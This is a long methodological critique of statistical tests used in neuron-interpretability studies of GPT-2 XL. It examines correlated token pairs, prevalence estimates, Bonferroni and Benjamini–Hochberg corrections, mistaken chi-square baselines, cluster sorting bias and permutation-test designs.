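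In a simple model, the similarity of a pair is the sum of one part from each token and an independent remainder. Neighbouring pairs then have a correlation, ρ, of at most 0.5. The variance of a gradual trend across the pairs rises by a factor of about 1 + 2ρ, so it at most doubles. In that worst case, the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would carry as much information) is about 50 instead of 99. Spearman's rho would have to reach 0.28 instead of 0.20 to be significant, and a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 17% of the time, or 11% if ρ were 0.25.

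The p-values for individual neurons are therefore probably too small, though we can't tell from this calculation by how much. Researchers could avoid the problem by using every second pair, which gives 50 pairs with no token in common. They could also shuffle the order of the 100 tokens many times, form new successive pairs each time, and see how often the shuffled trend is as strong as the real one. The shuffled pairs share tokens in the same way as the real ones, so this comparison accounts for the sharing.

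Tests that treat each token occurrence as an independent case have a similar problem when several occurrences come from the same document. Two occurrences of "tea" in one article share a subject and style, so their activations tend to be alike. Suppose a sample has ten occurrences from each of 100 documents, and activations within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average activation is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be if the occurrences were independent, and the effective sample size is about 357 instead of 1,000. Correcting for this would raise a p-value of 0.012 to about 0.14.

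If every document contains both words for drinks and other words, ignoring the documents would make the p-value too large instead. Comparing the two kinds of words within each document cancels out whatever that document adds to both.

Averaging by token type prevents a frequent word from counting thousands of times, but some averages are more reliable than others. OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, or about 76 per vocabulary entry, and because some words are much more common than others, many entries must appear only a few times. Suppose two types both have a true average activation of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across occurrences. If one occurs four times, it has about a 2% chance of averaging more than 2.0, while a type that occurs 400 times has practically none. A ranking by average activation therefore favours rare types that happened to appear in contexts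 where the neuron activates strongly. This noise usually weakens the relation between activation and any other variable, which makes p-values too large.

Ranking tokens by average activation can also leave a neuron's real subject off the list. Pichat and colleagues mention a neuron, described by OpenAI, that responds to "together" only after "get". If 5% of the occurrences of "together" follow "get" and activate the neuron at 4.0, and the rest leave it at zero, the average for "together" is 0.2. Any word that activates the neuron at 0.3 in every context would rank higher. Correcting the p-value cannot fix this, because averaging discards the differences between contexts before the test is run.

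### The case for top tokens

Researchers still have good reasons to look at top tokens. A neuron that responds to one token in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of responding anywhere in a random sample of 1,000, but a search for the highest activations finds its responses. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote better explanations from highly activating text than from random text. *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges that top inputs may also be enough to understand some of the features that researchers prefer to neurons, because those features more often have a single meaning.

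A neuron's strong activations are important at the tokens where they occur, but they need not account for most of its overall effect. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the network by adding a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so an activation of 3.0 adds thirty times as much as one of 0.1. But if a neuron reaches 3.0 at one token in a thousand and 0.1 at half of the others, its activations over a thousand tokens add up to 3 from the strong activation and about 50 from the weak ones.

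A neuron's strong response to a token does not show that the model relies on that neuron. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced one neuron's activation with the value it had for another input. If the neuron carried the concept named in its explanation, the model's answer should have changed to match the other input. They found no evidence that any of the neurons they tested carried the concept.

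A top list includes every token type whose average activation is above a certain level, so no type missing from it has a higher average in that collection of texts than the hundredth core-token. A researcher can therefore say what a neuron responds to most strongly on average. The list can also refute a claim that a neuron responds strongly to only one kind of token. "Vanilla" appears between "Denmark" and "Switzerland" on the list for neuron 113, so that neuron does not respond strongly only to countries.

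A significant trend across a neuron's core-tokens, in a test that accounts for shared tokens, is evidence that activation and similarity are related within that neuron's list. To test whether this also holds for the neuron's weaker responses, researchers would need tokens from the rest of its activation range. To test whether it holds for other kinds of text, they would need a second dataset. The first test would not require new data, because OpenAI's public files on GPT-2 XL include random samples of text alongside the top-activating ones, according to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

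## What does the share of neurons passing a test show about a layer?

In layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, 32.52% of neurons had a significant rank correlation in the convergence tests, and 74.45% had a positive one. Both figures depend on how noisy the tests are as well as on the neurons, so neither directly measures how common convergence is. A reader who overlooked the noise could conclude from the first figure that a minority of neurons show convergence, or from the second that most do.

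### Three claims about a layer

The statement "layer 0 shows convergence" could mean that at least one neuron in the layer converges, that the average correlation is positive, or that more than a stated share of the neurons converge. Each of these claims has a different null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| At least one neuron has the effect | No neuron has it (the global null) | Compare the number of significant neurons with the number expected by chance |
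| The average effect is positive | The average effect is zero | One-sample t-test, with each neuron's effect size as one case |
| More than a share γ₀ of neurons have the effect | At most γ₀ of them have it (the prevalence null) | Compare the number of significant neurons with the most that a prevalence of γ₀ would produce on average |

If no neuron in layer 0 had any trend, about 320 of its 6,400 neurons would still pass a test at the 0.05 level. If we treat the neurons as independent, 350 passing would be enough to reject this global null, and about 2,081 passed. But this is a weak conclusion, because it means only that activation and similarity are related in at least one neuron in the layer.

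The average effect is more informative than the share of neurons passing a test, but it may not describe a typical neuron. An average rho of 0.10 could come from a layer in which every neuron has a rho of 0.10, or from one in which a fifth of the neurons have 0.50 and the rest have zero. An average of zero can also hide individual effects that cancel out. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) simulated 50 people whose individual effects varied around zero, with 500 measurements of each person. A t-test correctly found no significant average effect, yet 32 of the 50 people had significant individual effects, some positive and some negative.

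When a measure's true value cannot fall below chance, a test of its average is a test of the global null. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, found this problem in brain imaging, where researchers often train a classifier on each person's brain activity and test whether the average accuracy is above chance. A person's measured accuracy can fall below chance through noise, but the true accuracy cannot, because the amount of information in brain activity cannot be negative. The true average can therefore equal chance only if every person is at chance, so a significant result shows only that some people have the effect. Spearman's rho can truly be negative, so a t-test on the rhos of layer 0 avoids this problem, though a t-test on their absolute values would have it.

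Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing prevalence instead, and propose calling an effect "typical" if a majority of the population has it. If exactly half of the neurons in layer 0 converged and the tests detected all of them, an average of 52.5% of the layer would be significant, because 5% of the other half would pass by chance. Rejecting the null hypothesis that at most half of the neurons converge would take about 3,430 significant neurons, and layer 0 has only 2,081. The significance tests therefore don't establish that convergence is typical, but they don't refute it either, since they may have missed many converging neurons.

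The particular test that Allefeld and colleagues describe uses only the weakest result in the sample. If N people are tested and the weakest result has an individual p-value of p, the p-value for a prevalence of at most γ₀ is

((1 − γ₀)p + γ₀)^N

For twelve people whose weakest result has a p-value of 0.05, the method gives a p-value of 0.0004 for the claim that most people show the effect. It suits small groups with clear effects, like the twelve people in the paper's example. In a layer of 6,400 neurons, the weakest result will almost certainly show no effect, so the test will fail however common the effect is.

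Prevalence tests usually treat the units as a sample from a larger population, but a study of layer 0 can test every neuron in it, so the claim may be about those neurons alone. Benjamini and Heller's partial conjunction hypothesis (2008) covers this case. *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* (2021) defines the null hypothesis as the claim that at most r − 1 of n individual null hypotheses are false. Rejecting it means that at least r of the n neurons have the effect.

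One simple test multiplies the r-th smallest p-value by n − r + 1. Take ten invented neurons with these p-values:

0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.018, 0.024, 0.04, 0.15, 0.35, 0.60, 0.85

For r = 2, the result is 9 × 0.004 = 0.036, so at least two neurons have the effect. For r = 3, it is 8 × 0.009 = 0.072, which is not significant. The r = 3 calculation works because, if only two neurons had the effect, at least one of the three smallest p-values would belong to one of the eight neurons without it. The probability that any of those eight has a p-value of 0.009 or less is at most 8 × 0.009, even if the neurons are correlated.

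A claim about a majority of the neurons in layer 0 would require r = 3,201. Only about 2,081 neurons had p-values below 0.05, so this test cannot support that claim either.

### From the share significant to the prevalence

A neuron can be significant because it has the effect and the test detected it, or because the test gave a false alarm. Let γ be the prevalence, α the probability of a false alarm in a neuron without the effect, and β the power, which is the probability of a significant result in a neuron with the effect. The expected share of significant neurons is then

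share significant = α(1 − γ) + βγ

which rearranges to

γ = (share significant − α) / (β − α)

With α = 0.05 and perfect power, the 32.52% in layer 0 implies a prevalence of about 0.29. That would mean 1,854 neurons have the effect, all of them significant, and 227 of the other 4,546 are false alarms. With a power of 0.5, the same percentage implies a prevalence of about 0.61. In that case 3,914 neurons have the effect and half of them are significant, which together with 124 false alarms again gives 2,081 significant neurons. If the power were only 0.3252, every neuron in the layer could have the effect.

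The share of neurons that pass the test is therefore compatible with any prevalence from 0.29 to 1. This range is wide because the test's power is unknown, and having many neurons hardly narrows it. If the neurons are treated as independent, their large number reduces the sampling error in the lower limit of 0.29 to about 0.01 in either direction.

Ince and colleagues avoid choosing a value for the power because it depends on the size of the effect, which varies between individuals. Instead, they estimate the share of the population that would give a true positive in the test used. The calculation is the same as assuming perfect power, so for layer 0 it gives 0.29, a lower bound on the share of neurons that truly have a trend. They suggest applying the method to brain cells, for example to estimate the share of neurons in one part of a rodent's thalamus that respond to the speed of whisker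 movement. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* also lists artificial neural networks among the possible subjects.

Because the test is two-sided, the 0.29 covers trends in either direction, and the figure for convergence alone must be somewhat lower.

### Why the share grows with the number of tokens

Testing each neuron on more tokens gives each test more power, so more neurons pass even though the layer has not changed. The following calculation assumes that every neuron has a true rho of 0.10 and that the pairs are independent.

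| Pairs per neuron | Neurons significant | Neurons with positive rho | Prevalence estimate if power is assumed perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8% | 68% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 11% | 75% | 0.06 |
| 99 | 17% | 84% | 0.12 |
| 200 | 29% | 92% | 0.25 |
| 400 | 52% | 98% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

In every row, the true prevalence is 1. A researcher with 50 pairs per neuron would report that about a tenth of the layer shows the effect, and one with 1,000 pairs would report nine tenths. Ince and colleagues also found, in simulations of people, that the estimated prevalence depended mainly on the number of trials per person. Adding people made the estimate less variable but did not raise it.

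The share of neurons passing a test is comparable between two layers only if their neurons have similar numbers of tokens and similar amounts of noise. Pichat and colleagues used 99 pairs for every neuron, which makes the difference between 32.52% in layer 0 and 39.80% in layer 1 easier to interpret. Extending the lists to 1,000 core-tokens would increase statistical power, but it would also include weaker activations, where the true correlation may be different.

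### How 33% and 74% can describe the same layer

With 99 independent pairs, a neuron's measured rho has a standard error of about 0.10, which is also the average rho in layer 0. Suppose every neuron has a true rho of exactly 0.10. A measured rho must reach about 0.20 to be significant, which is one standard error above the true value, so only about 17% of neurons would be significant. About 84% would be positive, because a measured rho is positive unless it falls more than one standard error below the true value. A weak effect in every neuron would therefore produce a large gap between the percentage of neurons that are positive and the percentage that are significant.

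The published figures are 33% and 74%, so this simple version predicts too few significant neurons and too many positive ones. Allowing the true rhos to vary between neurons corrects both errors, because some neurons then have stronger trends and others have negative ones.

The size of this variation follows from the published figures if the true rhos have a normal distribution. When 74.45% of normally distributed values are above zero, their mean is 0.657 standard deviations above zero. The mean is 0.10, so the standard deviation of the measured rhos is 0.10 / 0.657 = 0.152. Part of this is noise, and variances add:

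0.152² = 0.101² + s²

The standard deviation s of the true rhos is therefore about 0.11. Measured rhos with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.152 would exceed 0.20 in about 26% of neurons and fall below −0.20 in about 2.5%. Under this model, about 29% of neurons would be significant.

A very different layer would give almost the same figures. If half of its neurons had a true rho of 0.20 and the other half had a true rho of 0, the average would again be 0.10.

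| True rhos in the layer | Neurons significant | Neurons with positive rho |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 in every neuron | 17% | 84% |
| Normal, with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.11 | 29% | 74% |
| 0.20 in half of the neurons, zero in the rest | 28% | 74% |
| Published figures for layer 0 | 32.52% | 74.45% |

The models in the second and third rows fit about equally well but imply different shares of converging neurons. In the normal model, about 81% of neurons truly have a positive rho, and in the other only 50% do. So a share of positive results well above one half doesn't prove that most neurons converge, because neurons without any trend come out positive half the time.

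The number of neurons with a significantly *negative* rho would help distinguish the two models. It should be about 160 if the true rhos are normally distributed and about 80 if half of them are zero. Pichat and colleagues report only one share for positive and negative rhos combined. A histogram of all 6,400 rhos would be even more useful.

These calculations assume that the average is exactly 0.10, that the 99 pairs are independent, and that every neuron's rho is equally noisy. The neurons need not be independent, because correlation between them makes the observed shares less certain without changing their expected values. An average of 0.105, which would also appear as 0.10, raises the normal model's prediction only from 29% to 31%. For layer 1, the same method again gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 and predicts that 34% of neurons are significant, but the published figure is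 39.80%. The normal model predicts too few significant neurons in both layers, so strong trends are probably more common than a normal curve allows.

If the true rhos vary continuously, practically no neuron has a rho of exactly zero, so the prevalence of "some trend" is 100%. It is more useful to report the prevalence of trends above a minimum size. In the normal model, about half of the neurons have a true rho above 0.10, and 19% have one above 0.20. Ince and colleagues similarly recommend estimating prevalence for a range of effect sizes instead of only at the threshold for significance.

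### What dependent pairs would change

Successive pairs share a token, so they are not independent. The table shows the calculations for layer 0 repeated with correlations between neighbouring pairs of up to 0.5, the worst case.

| Correlation between neighbouring pairs | False alarm rate | Prevalence, perfect power | Prevalence, power 0.5 | Standard deviation of true rhos, normal model | Neurons with a truly positive rho, normal model |
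|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 97% |

Dependence moves the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. It lowers the prevalence estimated from significant results, because more of those results could be false alarms. It also means that noise accounts for more of the variation between neurons, so the true rhos must lie closer to 0.10 and fewer of them can be negative. The global null is still untenable, because if no neuron had a trend, even a false alarm rate of 0.17 would produce only about 1,060 significant neurons.

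Statisticians have met the same difficulty in other fields. Jin and Cai, in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects*, warn that seemingly negligible errors in the assumed null distribution can greatly change later results. *A generalized Fourier approach to estimating the null parameters* (2009) describes a case where the textbook null distribution had a variance of 1, but the statistician Bradley Efron argued that 2.5 was more appropriate. With a variance of 2.5, a test designed to give 5% false alarms under the textbook null would give about 21%.

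### Which neurons have the effect?

The number of significant neurons in a layer can be evidence that many neurons have a property, but it does not show which of the significant ones are false alarms. If the prevalence in layer 0 is 0.29 and the power is perfect, about 227 of the 2,081 significant neurons (11%) are false alarms. With the strongest dependence in the table above, false alarms make up 41%.

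The problem is worse when few or no neurons have the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for multiple tests. The paper demonstrates the same error by running sentences from 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and correlating many summaries of its activations with whether each sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at 0.05, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a standard correction.

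The strictest common correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 6,400 neurons and a level of 0.05, each p-value must be below about 0.000008. This keeps the probability of even one false positive in the layer at or below 5%, but it makes real correlations much harder to detect. With 99 pairs, a neuron would need a measured rho of about 0.43 to pass, and one with a true rho of 0.20 would pass less than 1% of the time.

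Bonferroni's method works better when each test has plenty of data or the effects are large. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses it to compare neurons' activations on original and AI-generated text, with a cutoff of about one in 100 million for 98,304 tests. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) also uses it for neurons, but uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for whole layers and for attention heads, the separate parts that make up an attention layer.

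The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected proportion of false discoveries among all discoveries. A researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable false discovery rate. The researcher then selects the neurons with the k smallest p-values.

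For the ten invented neurons above and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is below its limit of 0.025, but the sixth, 0.04, is above its limit of 0.030, and the later ones are further above theirs. The procedure therefore selects five neurons. Bonferroni's method would select two, and using no correction would select six.

If the pairs are independent, then under the two models that came closest to the published figures, the procedure would select roughly 700 to 900 neurons in layer 0 at a false discovery rate of 5%, while Bonferroni's method would select fewer than 100. Averaged over hypothetical repetitions of the study, no more than about 45 of the 900 would be false alarms. This limit applies to the list as a whole, and a neuron near the bottom is more likely to be a false alarm than one near the top.

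The guarantee also requires correct p-values. If shared tokens make the p-values too small, the true rate of false discoveries will exceed 5%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some, but not all, kinds of correlated tests.

Readers can easily mistake a list like this for a measure of prevalence. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated an artificial copy that had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to sentiment. Enkhbayar then selected the features that predicted sentiment sufficiently better than their copies, with a target false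 discovery rate of 10%.

It selected 129 of 512 features, and Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% carried relevant information and 75% did not. The 75% doesn't follow, because the false discovery rate limits only the errors among the 129 selected features, about 13 of which might be false. It doesn't limit how many relevant features the test missed among the other 383. Testing on more than 4,096 sentences might have revealed some of them. The 512 were also the most active of 32,768 features, so the 25% does not describe the full set.

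Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. If every neuron in layer 0 had a true rho of 0.10, each significant neuron would have a measured rho of at least about 0.20 in absolute value, twice the true value. *Selective inference in complex research* (Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli, 2009) addresses the corresponding problem in genetics, where researchers want confidence intervals for the risk at the locations their tests selected. For neurons, the simplest remedy is to select them using one set of texts and estimate their effect sizes using another.

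Correcting for multiple tests does not show what the selected neurons do in the model. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select features associated with a model's answers, then measured the effect of switching features off. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example as an illustration after the main analysis, but their broader tests were consistent with it. Features selected by estimating the effect of an intervention had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlations or rank tests.

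## What should a layer-level result be compared with?

A chi-square test of a layer compares the number of neurons found there with the number expected by chance. If the expected number is wrong, even a tiny p-value is uninformative.

In the convergence tests, the expected share of neurons with a rising trend was one half. This figure is justified because, if a neuron's activations have nothing to do with the meanings of its core-tokens, every order of the 100 tokens is equally likely. Reversing an order leaves the same 99 pairs of neighbours but turns a rising trend in similarity into an equally strong falling one. Spearman's rho is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, and about half of the neurons should have a positive rho. The same argument holds approximately for the slope.

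For any other result, the expected share also has to be what the procedure applied to each neuron's tokens would produce if there were no relation. Some of the group's tests used a figure that was not derived this way. In the October study, for example, Pichat and colleagues found that significantly more than half of the neurons had an average similarity below 0.5, but there is no reason to expect half of them to fall below 0.5. The average in layer 0 is 0.38 with GPT-2 XL's embeddings but above 0.5 with the other three embedding models, so the same test would probably have shown the opposite with those models.

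### Pairs with low similarity

The October study proposed that a neuron's ranking of tokens contains sharp breaks in meaning, where two neighbouring tokens have very low similarity. Pichat and colleagues counted a pair as low if its similarity was in the bottom tenth of that neuron's range. For a neuron with layer 0's average minimum of 0.06 and average maximum of 0.82, the cutoff is about 0.14.

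On average, 5.057% of a neuron's pairs were low in layer 0 and 5.172% in layer 1. Pichat and colleagues compared these figures with an expected 1%, reasoning that low pairs would be almost nonexistent if tokens with similar activations also had similar meanings. They reported chi-squared values of 1,064 and 1,125.

For two categories, the chi-squared formula can be rewritten with the observed share p, the expected share e and the number of cases N:

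χ² = N (p − e)² / (e (1 − e))

Entering 0.05057, 0.01 and 6,400 gives a chi-squared value of 1,064, and replacing the first figure with 0.05172 gives 1,125. The published values therefore come from treating 5.057% as a share of the 6,400 neurons, or 324 neurons. But it is a share of pairs, and the neurons don't divide into 324 that have low pairs and the rest that have none. With the same percentages, using the 99 pairs of a single neuron as N would give 16, and using all 633,600 pairs in the layer would give about 105,000. In a guide to the chi-square test in *Biochemia Medica*, McHugh lists as the test's first assumption that the data are counts of cases and not percentages.

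The expected 1% is also impossible under the study's own definition. A neuron's least similar pair is always in the bottom tenth of that neuron's range, so every neuron has at least one low pair out of 99, or 1.01%.

Beyond that minimum, the share of low pairs depends mostly on the shape of the distribution of similarities. About 11% would be low if the 99 similarities were spread evenly over their range, and about 3% if they followed a normal curve. A gamma distribution with a slightly longer upper tail (a skewness of 0.5) gives about 5% and roughly reproduces the average minimum and maximum in layer 0. Real neurons can have such a tail, since the two neurons the study describes in detail have skewnesses of 0.85 and 0.48. The observed 5% may therefore reflect only the shape of the distribution, which is unrelated to activation.

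### Pairs with equal activations

Pichat and colleagues next looked at successive tokens whose activations were equal to two decimal places. If tokens with similar activations had similar meanings, they argued, these pairs should be among the most similar in their neuron. For each neuron they calculated a distance, d, the highest similarity of any successive pair minus the similarity of the pairs with equal activations. This distance was greater than Q1, the first quartile of the neuron's similarities, in 80.72% of neurons in layer 0 and 78.94% in layer 1, significantly more than the 75% they expected.

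The 75% comes from the definition of a quartile. Three quarters of a neuron's pairs have similarities above Q1, so a pair drawn at random has a 75% chance of exceeding it. If each neuron contributed one random pair, about 75% of neurons would contribute a pair above their own Q1. If each neuron instead contributed an average over many pairs, that average would stay close to the neuron's overall average. In layer 0, the overall average is 0.38 and Q1 is 0.27, so nearly every neuron would exceed Q1 even if activation were irrelevant.

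The test has a further problem, because d is not a similarity but a difference between two similarities. Adding 0.2 to every similarity would raise Q1 by 0.2 and leave d unchanged, so fewer neurons would pass although no pair had moved relative to any other. Something like this happened with the other embedding models, which give higher similarities:

| Embeddings (layer 0) | Q1 | Highest similarity minus average | Average d | Neurons with d above Q1 |
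|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.444 | 80.72% |
| Alibaba | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.310 | 3.13% |
| Mixedbread | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.312 | 8.69% |
| WhereIsAI | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.320 | 15.36% |

The study gives no chi-square result for the last three rows, which are all far below 75%.

The third column contains a better comparison. If pairs with equal activations were typical of the neuron's successive pairs, d would on average equal the highest similarity minus the average one. For all four sets of embeddings, the average d is within about 0.01 of that difference. Pairs with equal activations are therefore about as similar as other successive pairs. We can conclude little from this about whether activation matters, because most successive pairs have close activations.

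Testing whether tokens with similar activations also have similar meanings requires comparing neighbours with tokens further apart in the same list. The published averages allow a rough comparison. In a 2025 study, the group calculated the average similarity of all pairs within each quarter of a neuron's list. Averaged over the four quarters, this was 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1, whereas successive pairs averaged 0.38 and 0.42. Neighbours were slightly more similar than other pairs from the same quarter, perhaps because variants of a word, such as "vanilla" and "Vanilla", have similar embeddings and similar activations. The averages are not enough for a significance test, but they suggest a weak relation between closeness in activation and closeness in meaning, contrary to the October study's conclusion.

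Pichat and colleagues also compared the average similarity of the equal-activation pairs with the third quartile, Q3, and found the average lower in every neuron in both layers. This too would be expected if activation and similarity were unrelated. In layer 0, Q3 is 0.10 above the average similarity, and even an average of only 24 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03.

*Intra-neuronal attention within language models* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) also used Q3, but with an expected share of 50%. The study divided each neuron's core-tokens into four groups by clustering their activations, then counted the neurons in which a group's average similarity was below the Q3 of all the neuron's pairs. In layer 0, the third group's average was below Q3 in 59.48% of neurons, with a reported p-value of 0.0578.

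That p-value is correct for 59.48 cases out of 100. For 6,400 neurons, the chi-squared value would be 230 instead of 3.6, and the difference from 50% would be highly significant. But 50% is also the wrong comparison. If similar activations were unrelated to token similarity, the share should be at least about 75%, the figure for groups with a single pair, and close to 100% for large groups. A share of 59.48% would then mean that tokens with similar activations resemble each other more than chance predicts, whereas the study interpreted its results as a sign of low similarity within the groups. Before drawing that conclusion, one would have to check how the study treated groups of one token, because counting a token's similarity to itself, which is always 1, would have lowered the share.

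### Five clusters sorted by activation

The 2025 study also ran the reverse analysis, grouping tokens by meaning and comparing the groups' activations. Pichat and colleagues sorted each neuron's 100 core-tokens into five clusters by embedding similarity. They kept only the neurons in which every cluster had at least six tokens, which left 2,194 of the 6,400 neurons in layer 0. They labelled each neuron's clusters from K1, with the lowest average activation, to K5, with the highest.

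Pichat and colleagues found that the average activations of K1 and K5 differed by 0.82 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which they describe as a strong effect. But a gap was bound to appear, because they had chosen the labels by looking at the activations.

Take a neuron with four tokens, activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two clusters of two tokens each. There are three ways to form the clusters:

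| Clusters | Averages | Higher average minus lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 |

If meaning were unrelated to activation, all three would be equally likely and the average gap would be 1. In a layer of a million such neurons, the average gap would still be 1. Averaging over neurons cancels random errors that go in both directions, but it can't cancel this gap, which is never negative.

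The highest and lowest of five independent values from a normal distribution differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average. The average of 20 activations has a standard deviation 1/√20, or 0.224, times that of a single activation. With five clusters of 20 tokens each, sorting alone therefore produces an expected gap of 2.33 × 0.224 = 0.52 standard deviations between the highest and lowest cluster averages.

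Unequal clusters widen the gap, because small clusters have less stable averages. The study does not report its cluster sizes, but its minimum of six tokens limits how unequal they can be.

| Cluster sizes | Expected gap between K1 and K5 from sorting alone |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.52 |
| 6, 10, 16, 26, 42 | 0.65 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 76 | 0.86 |

The layer 0 gap of 0.82 is well above the figure for equal clusters but within the range of the table, so it is weak evidence on its own. The layer 1 gap of 1.00 is larger than sorting alone would produce with any of these cluster sizes.

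Pichat and colleagues also noticed that the gap between K4 and K5 was larger than the gap between K1 and K2, and took this as a sign that the highest activations distinguish meanings better. The four gaps between successive clusters in layer 0 were 0.24, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.28. Sorting five clusters that differed only by chance would produce gaps of about 0.15, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.15, so the outer gaps should be larger anyway. The top gap would also exceed the bottom one if a neuron's few strongest activations were far above the rest, whatever the tokens meant.

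The study's Kruskal–Wallis test avoids this problem. It ranks all 100 tokens by activation and checks whether the average ranks of the five clusters differ more than expected by chance. The result does not depend on which cluster is labelled K1. The researchers formed the clusters from embeddings alone, so if meaning and activation were unrelated, about 5% of neurons (110 of the 2,194) would be significant. The published share is 21.46% (471 neurons). In layer 1 it is 31.43% of 2,192 neurons. When GPT-4 sorted the tokens instead, the shares were 18.39% and 29.87%.

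These shares are better evidence that activation is related to meaning than the gap between K1 and K5 is, but they cover only the neurons that met the minimum cluster size, about a third of each layer. Whether a share is significantly above 5% also depends on how independent the neurons are.

Another of the study's tests compared the clusters with perfect separation. For each of GPT-4's clusters, Pichat and colleagues counted the core-tokens, from any cluster, whose activations fell within that cluster's range. In layer 0, the range held about five times as many tokens as the cluster itself. They compared this with a ratio of 1, which would mean no overlap, and the difference was significant for almost every neuron. But a cluster of 20 tokens drawn at random from 100 would cover a range that holds about 92 of them, or 4.6 times its own size. The test shows that the clusters overlap, but the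 ratio is near what random clusters would give.

### A permutation test for a layer

Working out the expected result by hand requires assumptions about cluster sizes and the shapes of distributions. A permutation test avoids most of them by running the same analysis on shuffled data. Such tests can control false positives exactly and also work with non-standard statistics (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*), such as the gap between K1 and K5.

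For a layer of GPT-2 XL, the test would have six steps:

1. Choose one summary of the layer in advance, such as the average gap between K1 and K5 or the share of neurons with a positive rho.
2. Within each neuron, shuffle the activations among the 100 core-tokens. The neuron keeps the same tokens and the same set of activations, but any link between activation and meaning disappears.
3. Rerun the whole token-level analysis on the shuffled data. This includes forming new successive pairs, recalculating every threshold and relabelling the clusters from K1 to K5.
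4. Calculate the layer summary and record it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Add 1 to the number of shuffles whose summary was at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Rerunning everything in step 3 deals with the sorting problem. Sorting produces a gap between K1 and K5 even in the shuffled data, so the test compares the real gap with those gaps rather than with zero.

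The added 1 counts the real order as one of the possible orders. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle matched the real result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that the full set of permutations could never give a p-value of zero, so a random sample of them should not either. Zeros are especially harmful when a researcher corrects for multiple tests, because no correction can make them larger. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

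Step 2 leaves open whether each neuron should have its own shuffle. In brain research, separate shuffles are often appropriate. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* tested whether brain activity reveals what people taste or smell. It shuffled the labels within each participant 1,000 times. It then drew one shuffled result per participant, averaged them, and repeated this a million times to estimate the range of group averages expected by chance.

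Unlike participants, neurons share tokens, so a quirk in the embedding of "milk" could affect many neurons in the same way. Shuffling each neuron separately removes this shared effect, because "milk" may get a high activation in one neuron and a low one in the next, and these chance differences largely cancel out across the layer. The layer summary would then vary too little across shuffles, and its p-value would be too small.

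*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) recommends using only rearrangements that preserve the dependence in the original data. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* describes how this works for scans of radiation doses, which consist of small cubes called voxels. Researchers shuffle the labels but leave the voxel values unchanged, so neighbouring voxels stay correlated.

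Neurons have different core-tokens, so they cannot all use exactly the same shuffle. As a close substitute, a researcher could draw one random number for each token type, then assign each neuron's activations to its core-tokens in the order of those numbers, with the highest activation going to the core-token with the highest number. If "milk" were given a high number, it would rank high on every list that includes it.

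Separate shuffles would understate how much the layer summary varies by chance, but this shared shuffle probably overstates it, because real neurons do not all rank their shared tokens in the same order. A result that stands out against both would be convincing. Neither shuffle requires running GPT-2 XL again, because the activations and embeddings are already available.

### Networks with random weights

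A permutation test can show that activation and similarity are related, but not that training produced the relation. The two could also be related in a neuron with random weights, because the neuron's weighted sum is higher the further a token's vector points in the direction of those weights. The tokens that activate the neuron most therefore share part of their direction, which makes them more similar to each other.

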